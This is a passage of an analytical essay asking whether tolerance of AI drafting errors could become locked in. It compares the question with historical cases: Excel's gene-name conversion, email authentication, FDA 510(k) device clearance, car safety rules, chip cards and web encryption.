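A vendor that couldn't serve every applicant at once could also draw lots to decide which offices start this year and which wait for the improved model. Both groups would contain the same mix of relaxed and careful offices, so self-selection would leave no gap between them. The researcher would have to keep surveying offices that gave up on the tool, since dropping them would reintroduce self-selection. Where a lottery isn't possible, a simpler check is to ask each office how many mistakes it would accept from a human freelancer. If early adopters are more forgiving there too, they may have been more tolerant before they used the tool.

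A gap that remains after all this could still be harmless. Early adopters may have learned to check a report in 40 minutes instead of 90, which would make accepting more errors sensible. The researcher could test for this by offering every office an outside checker at the same fee, then asking again how many errors they would accept.

### The cost of meeting a standard rises with the installed base

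One test is to track what it costs each office to meet a fixed standard, such as no more than one false reference in 1,000. If the tools are merely immature, that cost should fall as models improve. If lock-in is at work, there should also be upward pressure on the cost as more offices settle into the looser arrangement. The cost has to be measured per office because the total grows with the number of offices anyway.

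Better models could hide signs of lock-in, so a researcher should ask for binding quotes that separate the price of the tool from the cost of changing over. In a hypothetical region where few offices use AI drafting, the quote might be £300 for the tool and £200 for retraining and new contracts. Three years later, when most offices use it, the tool might cost £100 and the changeover £600. The changeover cost is the relevant figure for lock-in, and it would have tripled while the total rose only from £500 to £700.

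Researchers can also look for lock-in in companies' submissions to regulators. When a government proposes an accuracy rule, some companies will object that nobody can meet it, some that it costs too much for anyone, and some that it costs too much for those who already have products in use. Only the last objection depends on the installed base, so if there is lock-in, its share should grow as adoption spreads. Companies have a motive to exaggerate, so researchers should compare the forecast costs with what companies spend if the rule passes. A request for *grandfathering*, which exempts products already on the market, is especially informative, because a company that wants an exemption only for its old products has more or less conceded that new ones could comply.

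### Tolerance outlasts the flaw

The economic historian Douglas Puffert writes in *Path dependence* that choices based on passing conditions can persist long after those conditions change. Contracts are a good place to look for such persistence. Each year, a researcher could record whether vendors promise any level of accuracy and pay customers when they miss it, then compare those terms with the measured error rate of the same product.

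Suppose a vendor promises to pay £500 for each false reference in a report with 40 references. This warranty would cost the vendor an average of £1,000 a report if one reference in 20 were false, but only £20 if one in 1,000 were. The vendor would be foolish to offer it at the higher error rate but could easily sell it at the lower one. If no vendor sells such a warranty at any price several years after errors have fallen to the lower rate, tolerance has persisted after the original problem was largely fixed. Researchers must check negotiated contracts as well as standard terms, because an old disclaimer is weak evidence of lock-in if any customer can have it removed by asking.

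*Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, sorted people's reactions to several kinds of error. It classed 20 percent of reactions to hallucinations as acceptance that AI can make mistakes and about 6 percent as demands for better accuracy. To measure expectations, researchers could repeat this with the same people as errors become rarer and see whether the acceptance fades.

Some delay is normal, and Galbraith and Kay warn that many cases that look like path dependence are just slow innovation. Jackson and Kollman (2012), in *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence*, separate processes in which early conditions keep mattering from those in which only recent history matters. Their earlier paper, *A Formulation of Path Dependence with an Empirical Example* (2010), states that in common models of change, path dependence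 requires the share of one period's value that carries over into the next to reach 1 at some point. Suppose two offices start 10 percentage points apart in the error rate they accept. If 80 percent of that gap carries over each month, it shrinks to about 0.7 points after a year, but if all of it carries over, it stays at 10.

### Offices refuse a fix that is nearly free

An office that tolerates errors only because better tools are expensive should accept a free improvement. Suppose a vendor adds a setting that leaves a gap wherever the tool can't find a real source. A research team could offer it to randomly chosen offices, pay for the retraining, and vary the extra price from nothing to £50 a report. The highest price that at least half the offices accept is a measure of what they will pay for reliability. If established offices will pay much less than new ones, or refuse the setting even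 at no charge, their history is probably the reason. If new offices also refuse it at no charge, people may dislike reports with gaps and not see the setting as an improvement.

The team could then make a joint offer that takes effect only if 50 offices sign up. An office that refuses alone but signs the joint offer has a coordination problem, like the 50 offices in the earlier example that would all gain from moving together. An office that refuses both may be content as it is, or may just dislike change. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020, *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*) distinguish path dependence from general inertia by its self-reinforcing feedback, and consider path dependence the exception among organisations. If refusals are as common after one month of use as after two years, inertia is the better explanation.

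### What would refute the claim

Garud and colleagues note that whether an arrangement looks permanent or temporary depends on how long one watches it. Someone who believes in lock-in could therefore always respond to any change by saying that the lock-in was real while it lasted. To prevent this, researchers should fix the observation period before they collect any data, perhaps at two contract renewals after the error rate has fallen.

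Lock-in among users would be refuted if offices chosen by lottery to start early came, within that period, to accept no more errors than the others, and took up free fixes as readily as new offices. Evidence against lock-in across the market would be changeover costs that stay flat or fall as adoption spreads, and warranties that appear soon after they become cheap to honour. A vendor that sold guaranteed accuracy at a profit and drew established customers away from its rivals would be stronger evidence against market lock-in than any survey.

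Mixed results are more likely. Users might adjust within weeks while contracts stay the same for years, which would refute lock-in of expectations but not lock-in of rules. That would be a legitimate finding, but it would support a much narrower claim than people usually make. Supporters of the lock-in claim should say in advance which kind of tolerance they expect to persist.

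## Older technologies in which an early flaw persisted

Language models are too new for anyone to have watched tolerance of their errors outlast the errors, but some older technologies have been in use long enough for people to see early flaws persist. Spreadsheets still turn gene names into dates, email arrives without reliable proof of who sent it, and US regulators let most new medical devices onto the market because they resemble older ones. In each case, people knew about the flaw for many years, complained about it and tried to repair it.

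Early flaws such as the QWERTY layout are famous because they lasted, so they cannot show how often early flaws last. If makers had fixed 97 of every 100 such flaws within a year or two, the other three could still have become famous. These cases can still show why a particular flaw persisted. Widespread use of the technology may have made the flaw harder to fix, or fixing it may never have been worthwhile for anyone able to do it.

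### Spreadsheets that turn genes into dates

Geneticists use short symbols for genes, and until a few years ago these included SEPT2 and MARCH1. Microsoft Excel changed these two to the dates 2-Sep and 1-Mar, without warning, when someone opened a list containing them. *Mistaken Identifiers* (2004), the first report of the fault, found that it affected at least 30 gene names and that nobody could recover the original names from the converted ones. Users could prevent the conversion by formatting a column as plain text before entering data, but they had to remember to do this every time, and a colleague who later opened the file with the wrong settings could bring the dates back.

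Genetics papers often come with lists of genes that other researchers download and reuse. Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016), in *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, screened 35,175 Excel files from 18 journals with a program that looked for dates and stray numbers among gene names, then checked every suspect file by hand. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6 percent) had at least one mangled name. BMC Bioinformatics, which had published the 2004 warning, had errors in 13.8 percent of its papers with gene lists. In about one in six of the affected files, nothing else identified the gene, so readers couldn't recover the original name.

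The 2016 paper attracted a lot of attention, and its lead author and a new team expected the error rate to fall afterwards, but it did not. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) checked 11,117 papers with gene lists from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 3,436 (30.9 percent). The yearly rate barely changed, from 30.1 percent in 2014 to 29.8 percent in 2016 and 31.4 percent in 2020. The number of affected papers more than doubled over those years, but only because more papers included gene lists. The Conversation's *Excel autocorrect errors still plague genetic research*, which presents the study to a wider public, therefore goes too far in describing the problem as getting worse. The yearly rates are a better guide than a comparison with the 2016 paper, because the later study covered many more journals and its software also detected names that had turned into five-digit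 numbers, which is how spreadsheets store dates internally.

In August 2020 The Verge reported that the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which assigns official names to human genes, had renamed 27 of them over the previous year or so because Excel misread their symbols as dates. MARCH1 became MARCHF1, for example, and SEPT1 became SEPTIN1. Elspeth Bruford, who coordinated the committee, told The Verge that Microsoft had "very little incentive" to change a feature that so many other people used.

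Renaming a gene takes a lot of work. Bruford, Braschi and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of being the HGNC*, explain that the committee first had to agree new symbols with the researchers who worked on each gene. In an earlier case, the naming committees contacted 115 researchers about renaming a single gene that nearly everyone called mTOR. Old papers keep the old symbols, so anyone searching the literature now has to look for both. The committee also has authority only over human genes. Abeysooriya and colleagues ran the gene names of other organisms through Excel too, and found 1,544 that it would turn into dates, across 104 species and other groups.

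The renaming didn't end the errors quickly, either. *Gene Updater*, a paper that presents a tool for repairing damaged lists, examined files that several journals published in June 2022 and found dates in 28 of the 81 files with gene symbols. The sample is small, and the earlier studies counted papers rather than files, but the result doesn't suggest a sharp drop. Database curators also still have to correct gene names that Excel has turned into dates. SSPsyGene's *How the Gene-Symbol Parser Works* describes one gene database's software, including a step that turns 9-Sep back into SEPTIN9.

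Microsoft did not let Excel users turn off automatic date conversion until October 2023, three years after the genes were renamed and 19 years after the first report of the problem. Fifadra's *Control data conversions in Excel*, a Microsoft announcement from 2022, had introduced a setting that switched off some automatic conversions, but it listed the one for dates as "planned but not yet available". Users still have to find the setting and turn the conversion off, and the setting has no effect while a macro (a small program inside a spreadsheet) is running, according to Fifadra's *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac*.

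Lock-in can explain why Microsoft didn't stop Excel from guessing at dates unless a user asked it to, since that would have annoyed the enormous number of people who type 1-Mar and want a date. It doesn't explain why Microsoft took 19 years to supply an off switch, which would have annoyed nobody. Bruford's explanation is the simplest. Geneticists are a tiny share of Excel's users, and they kept using it anyway, so Microsoft had little to gain from fixing the problem. The case is also a reason not to rely too much on vendors' ability to update AI models whenever they like, because Microsoft updated Excel throughout this period and left the conversion alone.

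Geneticists could have switched from Excel to another program. Abeysooriya and colleagues tested four spreadsheet programs and found that LibreOffice, which is free, no longer converted gene names, although it had done so in 2016. (Google Sheets left the names alone in 2016 but converted them by 2021.) Switching to LibreOffice would have required some relearning and caused some friction with colleagues who sent Excel files, but these difficulties were modest.

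Many researchers probably kept using Excel because the errors seldom hurt them. According to The Conversation's article, the fault affects about 30 genes out of roughly 44,000 and is unlikely to overturn the conclusions of any particular study. The researchers reply that an error this obvious shouldn't get past peer review, and that less obvious ones may be getting past it too. This is a good argument for better checking, but a laboratory that studies other genes still has no strong reason to abandon Excel. Any harm falls mostly on people who later download the list and need one of the 30. So researchers seem to have tolerated the fault mainly because it did them little harm, though it did some harm to others. Excel's installed base clearly explains only why the default setting persisted.

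### Email without proof of the sender

Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which dates from 1982. The receiving server accepts whatever address the sending server says a message comes from, much as a post office accepts any return address on an envelope. This design was sensible at the time. *The history and future of SMTP*, in Free Software Magazine, points out that connections were slow and unreliable, so the main problem was getting messages through at all, and that the people on the network were few enough to recognise each other.

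Klensin (2008), in *RFC 5321*, the revised specification of SMTP, called the system "inherently insecure" because even fairly casual users could forge a sender's address. Klensin nevertheless described efforts to stop people from entering addresses other than their own as "largely misguided". A strict rule would also have blocked people who had come to rely on doing this for honest reasons, such as sending mail on a colleague's behalf or directing replies to a special address.

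Any repair therefore had to work alongside millions of servers that hadn't adopted it. Engineers added three standards on top of SMTP:

- **Sender Policy Framework (SPF)** is a public list of the servers that may send mail for a domain, the part of an address after the @ sign. The domain's owner publishes it.
- **DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM)** is a digital signature that the sending server attaches to each message. The receiving server checks it against a key that the domain's owner has published.
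- **DMARC** links these checks to the address that the reader sees. Without it, a forger could pass the SPF check for a domain of their own while displaying a bank's address. The owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail, which can be to do nothing, to quarantine them (usually in the spam folder) or to reject them.

SPF and DKIM had published specifications by 2007. DMARC came later. It did not reach the standards track of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet protocols, until 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

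For years, few domain owners adopted DMARC. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018) scanned the million most popular domains in October 2017 and found that, among those that received mail, 53.8 percent had an SPF record and 5.4 percent had a DMARC record. SPF has spread slowly outside the popular domains too. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) scanned 12.8 million domains and found SPF records on about half.

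*Towards the Adoption of Anti-spoofing Protocols* (2017) attributes this partly to the fact that such standards help little until enough domains have adopted them. In 2017, a mail provider that refused every message without a DMARC policy behind it would have turned away about 95 percent of those popular domains, and its customers would have left. Providers therefore had to accept mail without proof, so senders lost little by not providing any. Even senders who adopted the standards got limited protection. *SoK* (2018), a survey of research on email security, reports that few receiving servers rejected messages with invalid DKIM signatures.

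This is an example of Arthur's increasing returns in a real network, except that the option with the early lead was doing nothing. Persuading domain owners one at a time was unlikely to change that. In 2024 two very large mail providers, Google and Yahoo, began to require a DMARC record from organisations that send mail in bulk. Companies with newsletters complied because they could not risk losing every reader who uses Gmail. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found valid records on 29.1 percent of the top 1.8 million domains in 2023, 47.7 percent in 2025 and 52.1 percent in early 2026.

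A large share of those records, however, tell receivers to take no action on forged mail, which still met the requirement. Berezin, in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, analysed the top million domains in July 2026. The most common DMARC record, identical on 58,064 domains, consisted only of the version label and the instruction to do nothing. It didn't request the reports that owners can use to detect forgeries. Chenard, in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*, found a higher rate of enforcement among the most popular 100,000 domains. The table counts a policy as enforced if it asks receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

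| Survey in 2026 | Domains covered | Have a DMARC record | Share of those that enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasyDMARC, early 2026 | Top 1.8 million | 52.1% | 44% |
| Berezin, July | Top million | about 46% | 46.9% |
| Chenard, August | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58.1% | 64.0% |

EasyDMARC and Chenard's company, Palisade, both sell help with DMARC, so they have a commercial interest in the gap between publishing and enforcing it. Berezin, using an independent method, finds much the same gap and concludes that the 2024 requirements failed to move domains from publishing DMARC to enforcing it.

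His own numbers are a little more encouraging than that. He measures enforcement as a share of the domains with a DMARC record, and that group has grown quickly, so the number of protected domains can rise while the share stays flat. In July 2026, about 215,000 domains enforced DMARC. In 2017, only about one popular mail domain in 20 had a DMARC record, enforced or not. The requirements may have produced many unenforced records and a smaller number of enforced ones, though these surveys can't separate their effect from growth that would have happened anyway.

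Many owners stop at the empty record, some because they are afraid of losing genuine mail. One reader who replied to Berezin, Sean Kamath, runs two small mail servers for family and already has trouble getting messages accepted by Google and Microsoft. Kamath worried that a quarantine policy would make this worse and had no time to process the reports. Berezin answered that a correctly configured domain was at little risk, but conceded that quarantine does cause problems for mailing lists, one of the legitimate uses that Klensin wanted to protect. Among the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, more than 80 percent enforce their policies, according to EasyDMARC. Criminals have more to gain from impersonating a large bank than a family domain, and the bank has staff to do the work. Part of the remaining non-enforcement is therefore due to owners for whom the added protection doesn't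 justify the work and the risk of losing mail.

The installed base still explains much more here than it does for Excel. Someone designing email today could require proof of the sender from the start, but nobody could introduce that rule into the existing network, because every user needs to receive mail from servers that were already there. Large providers eventually solved the problem that individual owners couldn't. Google Workspace, Google's service for organisations, receives mail for 21.8 percent of the popular domains that Berezin could classify as having mail servers, not counting personal Gmail accounts. A provider that big can do what a trade association would have had to do for the 50 planning offices in the earlier example.

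A government department or a large insurer might do the same for AI tools by refusing to buy any without an accuracy guarantee. DMARC suggests that the buyer would need to specify what the guarantee must promise. If it asked only for a published accuracy policy, it would probably get thousands of policies that don't commit vendors to anything.

### Medical devices cleared by their likeness to old ones

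In 1976, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad power to review medical devices before they were sold. Thousands of kinds were already in use, and Congress let them stay on the market. It also let companies sell a new device without proving its safety from scratch if they could show that it was "substantially equivalent" to one already there. This route is known as 510(k), after a section of the law.

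A company using the FDA's 510(k) process first picks an older device for comparison, called the *predicate*. It must show that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology is also the same, that may be nearly enough. If the technology differs, the company must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Companies often do this with laboratory tests and no clinical trial. Once the FDA clears the device, another company can use it as a predicate. The highest-risk devices are supposed to go through a harder process, *premarket approval*, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

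When each new product is approved by comparison with an earlier one, small losses in accuracy can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the FDA clears a program that finds 92 of every 100 tumours on a set of scans. A second company's program finds 90, and reviewers judge it equivalent. A third company then compares its program, which finds 88, with the second. After five drops of two, the newest program misses 18 tumours where the original missed 8, although no reviewer approved a larger drop. A careful reviewer might notice the trend, and hospitals might refuse to buy the worse programs if they could tell them apart.

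*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced lines of descent among surgical meshes, the netting that surgeons implant to support weak tissue. Eleven meshes each had more than 100 descendants. Two of them, including Mersilene with 183 descendants, were already on sale before 1976, and the FDA's website has no information on their safety or effectiveness. Summaries for another six were missing from the FDA's database, though the law requires them. The remaining three summaries mentioned laboratory tests without giving results, and none contained clinical data. The manufacturers may hold better evidence than they have published, but a surgeon couldn't have learned from the public record what evidence supported the whole family of products.

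In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded that the 510(k) route could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness. Similarity to an older device is weak evidence of either if nobody ever assessed the older one. The committee advised the FDA to put its effort into designing a replacement rather than adjusting the existing system. The FDA had requested the study, but it refused to abolish the route and promised to improve it.

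Recall figures give some support to each side. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, cites an analysis of 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a reasonable chance of serious harm or death. In 71 percent of them, the FDA had cleared the devices through 510(k), the route most devices take. The review also cites figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. They show that between 2003 and 2007 the FDA handled 13,199 submissions through 510(k) for low-risk and moderate-risk devices, and only 217 original applications for premarket approval. Given those proportions, 71 percent is less than one would expect if the two routes produced equally risky devices.

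*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) followed 28,556 devices over time to compare premarket approval, the stricter review, with 510(k). At any given moment, a device with premarket approval was 2.7 times as likely to face a recall as one that came through 510(k), and 7.3 times as likely to face a high-risk recall. Riskier products go through the stricter review in the first place, so these figures don't show that it makes devices more dangerous. They also can't show that 510(k) is good enough, because nobody knows how the devices that went through it would have fared under the stricter review.

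Kushal Kadakia and colleagues addressed the committee's worry more directly in 2023 by comparing 510(k) devices with each other. Devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious kind of recall were about six times as likely to undergo one themselves. Some of that difference must come from the type of product, since devices based on a life-sustaining predicate are usually life-sustaining too, and any fault in them is serious. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with a system that treats similarity to a predicate as reassuring.

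In the FDA's defence, serious recalls are rare in absolute terms for at least some products. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, matched 3,194 devices that the FDA had cleared through 510(k) between 2008 and 2023 to its recall database. They found that 6.2 percent of the devices had been recalled, and 0.3 percent had the most serious kind of recall. A recall happens only after somebody notices a problem, so these figures are a minimum for the share of devices with problems.

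Whether lock-in explains the survival of 510(k) depends on the device. If every submission had gone through premarket approval, the FDA would have received about sixty times as many original applications between 2003 and 2007. A country writing its first device law today would face the same workload problem, and it would hardly require a clinical trial for each new type of surgical scissors. For simple products, then, clearing a device because it is similar to one already on the market is probably just the cheapest sensible choice.

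The law let some types of high-risk device that predated 1976 keep using the easier 510(k) route until the FDA called for full applications. This exemption was meant to be temporary, but three decades later the FDA still hadn't called for applications for all of them. The GAO found that the FDA had cleared 228 submissions for high-risk devices through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007, and concluded that the agency should either move these device types to a lower risk class or require premarket approval. Cost alone doesn't easily explain those clearances, because the FDA required the full process for newer devices in the same risk class. Among the examples in these three histories, this exemption comes closest to lock-in in the strict sense.

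### AI devices on the same route

Most medical AI tools also reach US hospitals through 510(k). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study of the 1,430 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list at the end of 2025, of which 1,376, or 96 percent, had taken this route. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI medical device authorization pathways* gives the same percentage for a larger total of 1,614. Of the remaining devices in that larger total, 40 used De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with no predicate, and 21 had premarket approval.

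Most devices of every sort take the same route, so a high share is not alarming in itself. But the evidence behind the AI devices is thinner than the number of clearances might suggest. Over three-quarters of them are for radiology, and AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could find registered trials for only 0.3 percent of the radiology tools. A company can learn a good deal without a trial by running its program on stored scans with known diagnoses and counting the mistakes. But this doesn't show whether doctors will catch those mistakes on a busy shift or whether patients end up better off, and Epic's sepsis tool also looked accurate until hospitals started using it.

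The drift in the tumour example is only a possibility for these devices, because none of these counts includes a comparison of error rates between generations. Such a comparison would be worth making soon. RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reported a study that found 903 AI devices on the list in August 2024. If IntuitionLabs' total is right, a rule requiring trial evidence for every AI device on sale would affect almost 80 percent more products now than it would have then. The cost per device need not have risen, so growth alone doesn't amount to lock-in. But each cleared device is also a potential predicate, which makes the easier route even easier for the next applicant. More companies also now have a reason to lobby against closing that route.

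## Older technologies in which a lax early norm was overturned

For decades, Americans also tolerated dangerous cars, payment cards that thieves could easily copy, and web pages that strangers could read in transit. Stricter norms eventually took hold in all three cases, but each change left part of the problem unsolved.

### Car safety

For the first half of the twentieth century, most people blamed car crashes on bad drivers. Campaigners called such a driver "the nut behind the wheel". The historian Amy Gangloff says in 99% Invisible's *The Nut Behind the Wheel* that the car's effect on who survived "wasn't even on the radar", although windscreens were plain plate glass that a person's head could go through.

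Carmakers had some evidence that buyers didn't care about safety. Ford promoted safety features in 1956, the model didn't sell, and the industry stopped mentioning safety in its sales pitches, according to Weingroff's *A Moment in Time* (2021). In November 1965 Ralph Nader, a lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed the carmakers. Nader accepted that drivers make mistakes, but told the Senate that those who do need a "second line of defense" and that a safer car was a more realistic aim than perfect driving. General Motors had hired private investigators to look for ways to discredit him, and its president apologised at a televised hearing. The Senate then passed a car safety bill 76 to 0, the House passed it 317 to 0, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966.

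The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required the government to set minimum safety standards, usually with six months to a year's notice, and banned the sale of new cars that failed them. Each standard covered only vehicles made after it took effect, so owners could keep driving or resell their old cars. This grandfathering was much less durable than the 510(k) route for medical devices. A carmaker could not defend a 1970 model by showing that it was like the 1965 one, so the exemption disappeared as the old cars wore out.

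That took a long time, and it still does. About 4.5 percent of American vehicles are scrapped each year, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), and their average age has since reached 13 years, according to Herald Economy's *새차 너무 비싸”…차 한번 사면 13년씩 타는 미국인들* (2026). Canadian Underwriter's *Advances in auto safety technology take 30 years to spread* (2012) describes a forecast that forward collision warning, which alerts drivers to an obstacle ahead, would reach 95 percent of vehicles in 2034 if every new car had it from 2013, and in 2049 without a requirement.

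US road deaths fell from 5.50 per 100 million vehicle miles travelled in 1966 to 1.19 in 2024, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026). The latest full-year estimate is 1.10 for 2025, a fifth of the 1966 rate, in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets vehicle safety standards. The rate for the first half of 2026 was 1.02, according to Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, but the second half of the year is usually worse.

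### How much of the fall did the standards cause?

The standards certainly did not cause all of the decline in the death rate. The rate had already dropped from 21.02 in 1923 to 4.92 in 1961, or about 3.7 percent a year, which is faster than the average of 2.7 percent a year since 1966. It did rise between 1961 and 1966, so the standards may have restarted the decline. But the baby boomers were learning to drive in those years, and the rate would have improved somewhat anyway once they grew out of their most dangerous age.

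In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in Fraser Institute, *Regulation*, 2023). He argued that people take more risks when a crash is less likely to hurt them, and that the additional deaths among pedestrians and others outside the car cancel out the lives saved inside it (Fraser Institute, 2023; Peltzman, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, 1975).

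Later studies mostly contradicted Peltzman. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations for deaths over time and found them unstable. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, reran the basic model on richer data and found that the laws had reduced deaths, with little or no sign of extra risk-taking. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, did find some extra risk-taking, but the equipment's protective effect appeared to far outweigh it.

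In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Kahane, a retired NHTSA researcher, gives the largest estimate of the benefit. He calculated that safety equipment saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. He started with actual deaths and estimated how many more there would have been as each piece of equipment was removed in turn. For example, if 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with airbags, about 510 would have died without the airbags, which cut the risk of death in such crashes by about 25 percent. Without belts as well, 879 would have died, and if the cars also had the rigid steering columns of 1960, 1,000 would have died. Kahane estimated that, given the same driver and roads, an occupant's risk of death was 56 percent lower in the average vehicle on the road in 2012 than in one from the late 1950s.

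It is tempting to credit the 1966 Act with all 613,501 lives, and Weingroff does attribute them to government mandates. Kahane's total includes features that makers added voluntarily or before any rule required them. It also depends on people wearing their belts. The largest gains came when states passed laws requiring that, and the estimate of lives saved each year rose from about 4,800 in 1984 to about 11,300 in 1988. Even on Kahane's figures, a great deal of the fall had other causes. If vehicles had stayed as they were and nobody had worn a belt, the death rate in 2012 would have been roughly 2.6 instead of 1.14, which is still less than half the 1966 rate. (This slightly overstates the effect of the equipment, since the 56 percent applies only to people inside cars and light trucks.)

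In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that most studies of this kind can't establish cause because they use police records of crashes, which leave out trips without a crash. Crash records alone can't show whether cautious people are more likely to wear belts, or whether belts make people less cautious. So I wouldn't trust any precise figure for the standards' share. The change in the norm is much easier to establish, since a carmaker can no longer leave out seat belts and blame the driver.

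### Payment cards

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can write it onto a blank card and buy things with it. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copied code can't be used for the next one. Britain had largely moved to chip cards by 2006, but the United States kept the stripe for almost another decade.

American banks had reasons to delay switching to chip cards. Shops could cheaply check each purchase with the bank over a phone line, which let banks block some fraud, and the remaining losses were small relative to total spending. The Nilson Report, a trade newsletter, put worldwide card fraud in 2015 at about seven cents for every $100 spent. Federal law capped a credit card customer's loss at $50, and banks often waived even that, so customers had little reason to demand a safer card. Chip cards also improved security only in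 shops with chip readers, so banks and shops each had little reason to move first.

Visa announced in 2011 that it would change who paid for counterfeit card fraud in American shops from 1 October 2015, and the other big networks adopted the same date. Until then, the bank that issued the card usually bore the loss. Suppose a thief copied a card's stripe and used the fake to buy a $600 television. Under the new rule, the shop lost the $600 if the real card had a chip but the shop's terminal could read only stripes. If the shop had a chip reader, the bank bore the loss, whether or not it had put a chip in the customer's card.

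The rule did not require merchants to buy new terminals. A café that thieves rarely targeted could keep its old one and accept the risk, but an electronics shop would have been foolish to do so. Visa counted about 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million by 2019. It reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded was 87 percent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. That figure somewhat overstates the rule's effect because it excludes shops without chip readers, where thieves with fake cards would naturally go.

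Much of the fraud moved from shops to remote purchases, which are mostly online, where a chip doesn't protect a card number typed into a website. The Federal Reserve estimated that fraud on in-person purchases fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote purchases rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. Combined fraud rose by about 6 percent in the first full year of the new rule. Online shopping was growing quickly anyway, so thieves displaced from shops can't account for all of the rise in remote fraud, but the rule didn't reduce card fraud overall that year.

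The networks also made exceptions where replacement was expensive. Fuel stations, which had to refit or replace their pumps, first had until October 2017, and the networks later extended the deadline to October 2020 and then to April 2021. Although the norm has changed, cards still carry a stripe for terminals that can't read chips. Mastercard plans to have none left on its cards by 2033.

### Web encryption

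When someone opens an unencrypted web page, anyone who controls part of the network along the way can read or alter it. On a café's open wifi, that could include a stranger at the next table. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, appeared in the mid-1990s, but for most of the next twenty years only banks, shops and login pages routinely used it.

A site owner who wanted HTTPS had to get a certificate, a file that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right site. Certificates usually cost money, and somebody had to install each one by hand and remember to renew it. For a blog or a local newspaper, this was extra work with no obvious benefit, since any harm from snooping fell on readers. Some advertising networks also served only unencrypted adverts, so switching could cost a site revenue.

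Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates were free, and software on a site's own server could request and renew them automatically. Browser makers meanwhile added warnings to unencrypted pages. From January 2017, Google's Chrome showed the words "Not secure" beside the address of unencrypted pages that asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. The pages still loaded, so a browser maker could apply the label without cutting its users off from half the web. Email providers had no similarly mild option when they considered refusing unauthenticated mail.

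According to Google, between 30 and 45 percent of page visits in Chrome were encrypted in 2015, depending on the type of device. By about 2020, 95 to 99 percent were. The 2018 label gets more credit for this than it deserves, since Google reported that more than 68 percent of Chrome traffic on Windows and Android was already encrypted that February, five months before the label reached every page. Free certificates, earlier and narrower warnings, and decisions by a few very large sites to encrypt everything had caused much of the increase. The label probably mattered most for owners who would otherwise never have got round to encrypting their sites.

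Encryption protects the connection but does not show visitors who runs the site. Criminals can get free certificates too, and by 2023 nearly all phishing sites (fake sites that collect passwords) used HTTPS. Google replaced Chrome's padlock symbol that year, partly because only 11 percent of participants in one of its studies knew precisely what it meant.

### What the three reversals had in common

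| | Cars | Payment cards | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore most of the losses before | People in and around cars | Banks that issued the cards | Visitors to the site |
| Who acted for everyone | Congress | A few card networks | A few browser makers and a free certificate authority |
| What failing to improve then cost | The right to sell the car | The value of the fraud | A warning in front of visitors |
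| How quickly old products wore out | Over decades | Over a few years for cards, longer for fuel pumps | Within weeks for browsers |
| Available fix | Belts, better door locks, steering columns that absorb impact | Chips already common in Europe | Free, automatic certificates |

Replacement speed varied greatly, which suggests that it affects how long a reversal takes more than whether one happens. Costs also varied, from a free certificate to a fuel pump refit expensive enough to delay the rule by more than five years.

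In all three cases, somebody with power over a whole market put pressure on the people who could remove the fault. Whether the pressure was a legal ban, a $600 bill or an embarrassing label made little difference, but it mattered that compliance was easy to check. A browser can immediately detect whether a page uses encryption, a card network can record whether a terminal read a chip, and an engineer can test a door lock. Google and Yahoo's email rule was just as easy to check, but domain owners could satisfy it with a policy that requested no action against mail that failed authentication.

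These conditions come from three successes, and some of them may well have been present in failures too. Excel had a single gatekeeper and regular updates, and its gene-name fault was easy to fix, but geneticists still waited 19 years for the fix. The most obvious missing condition was a cost to Microsoft for leaving the fault in place.

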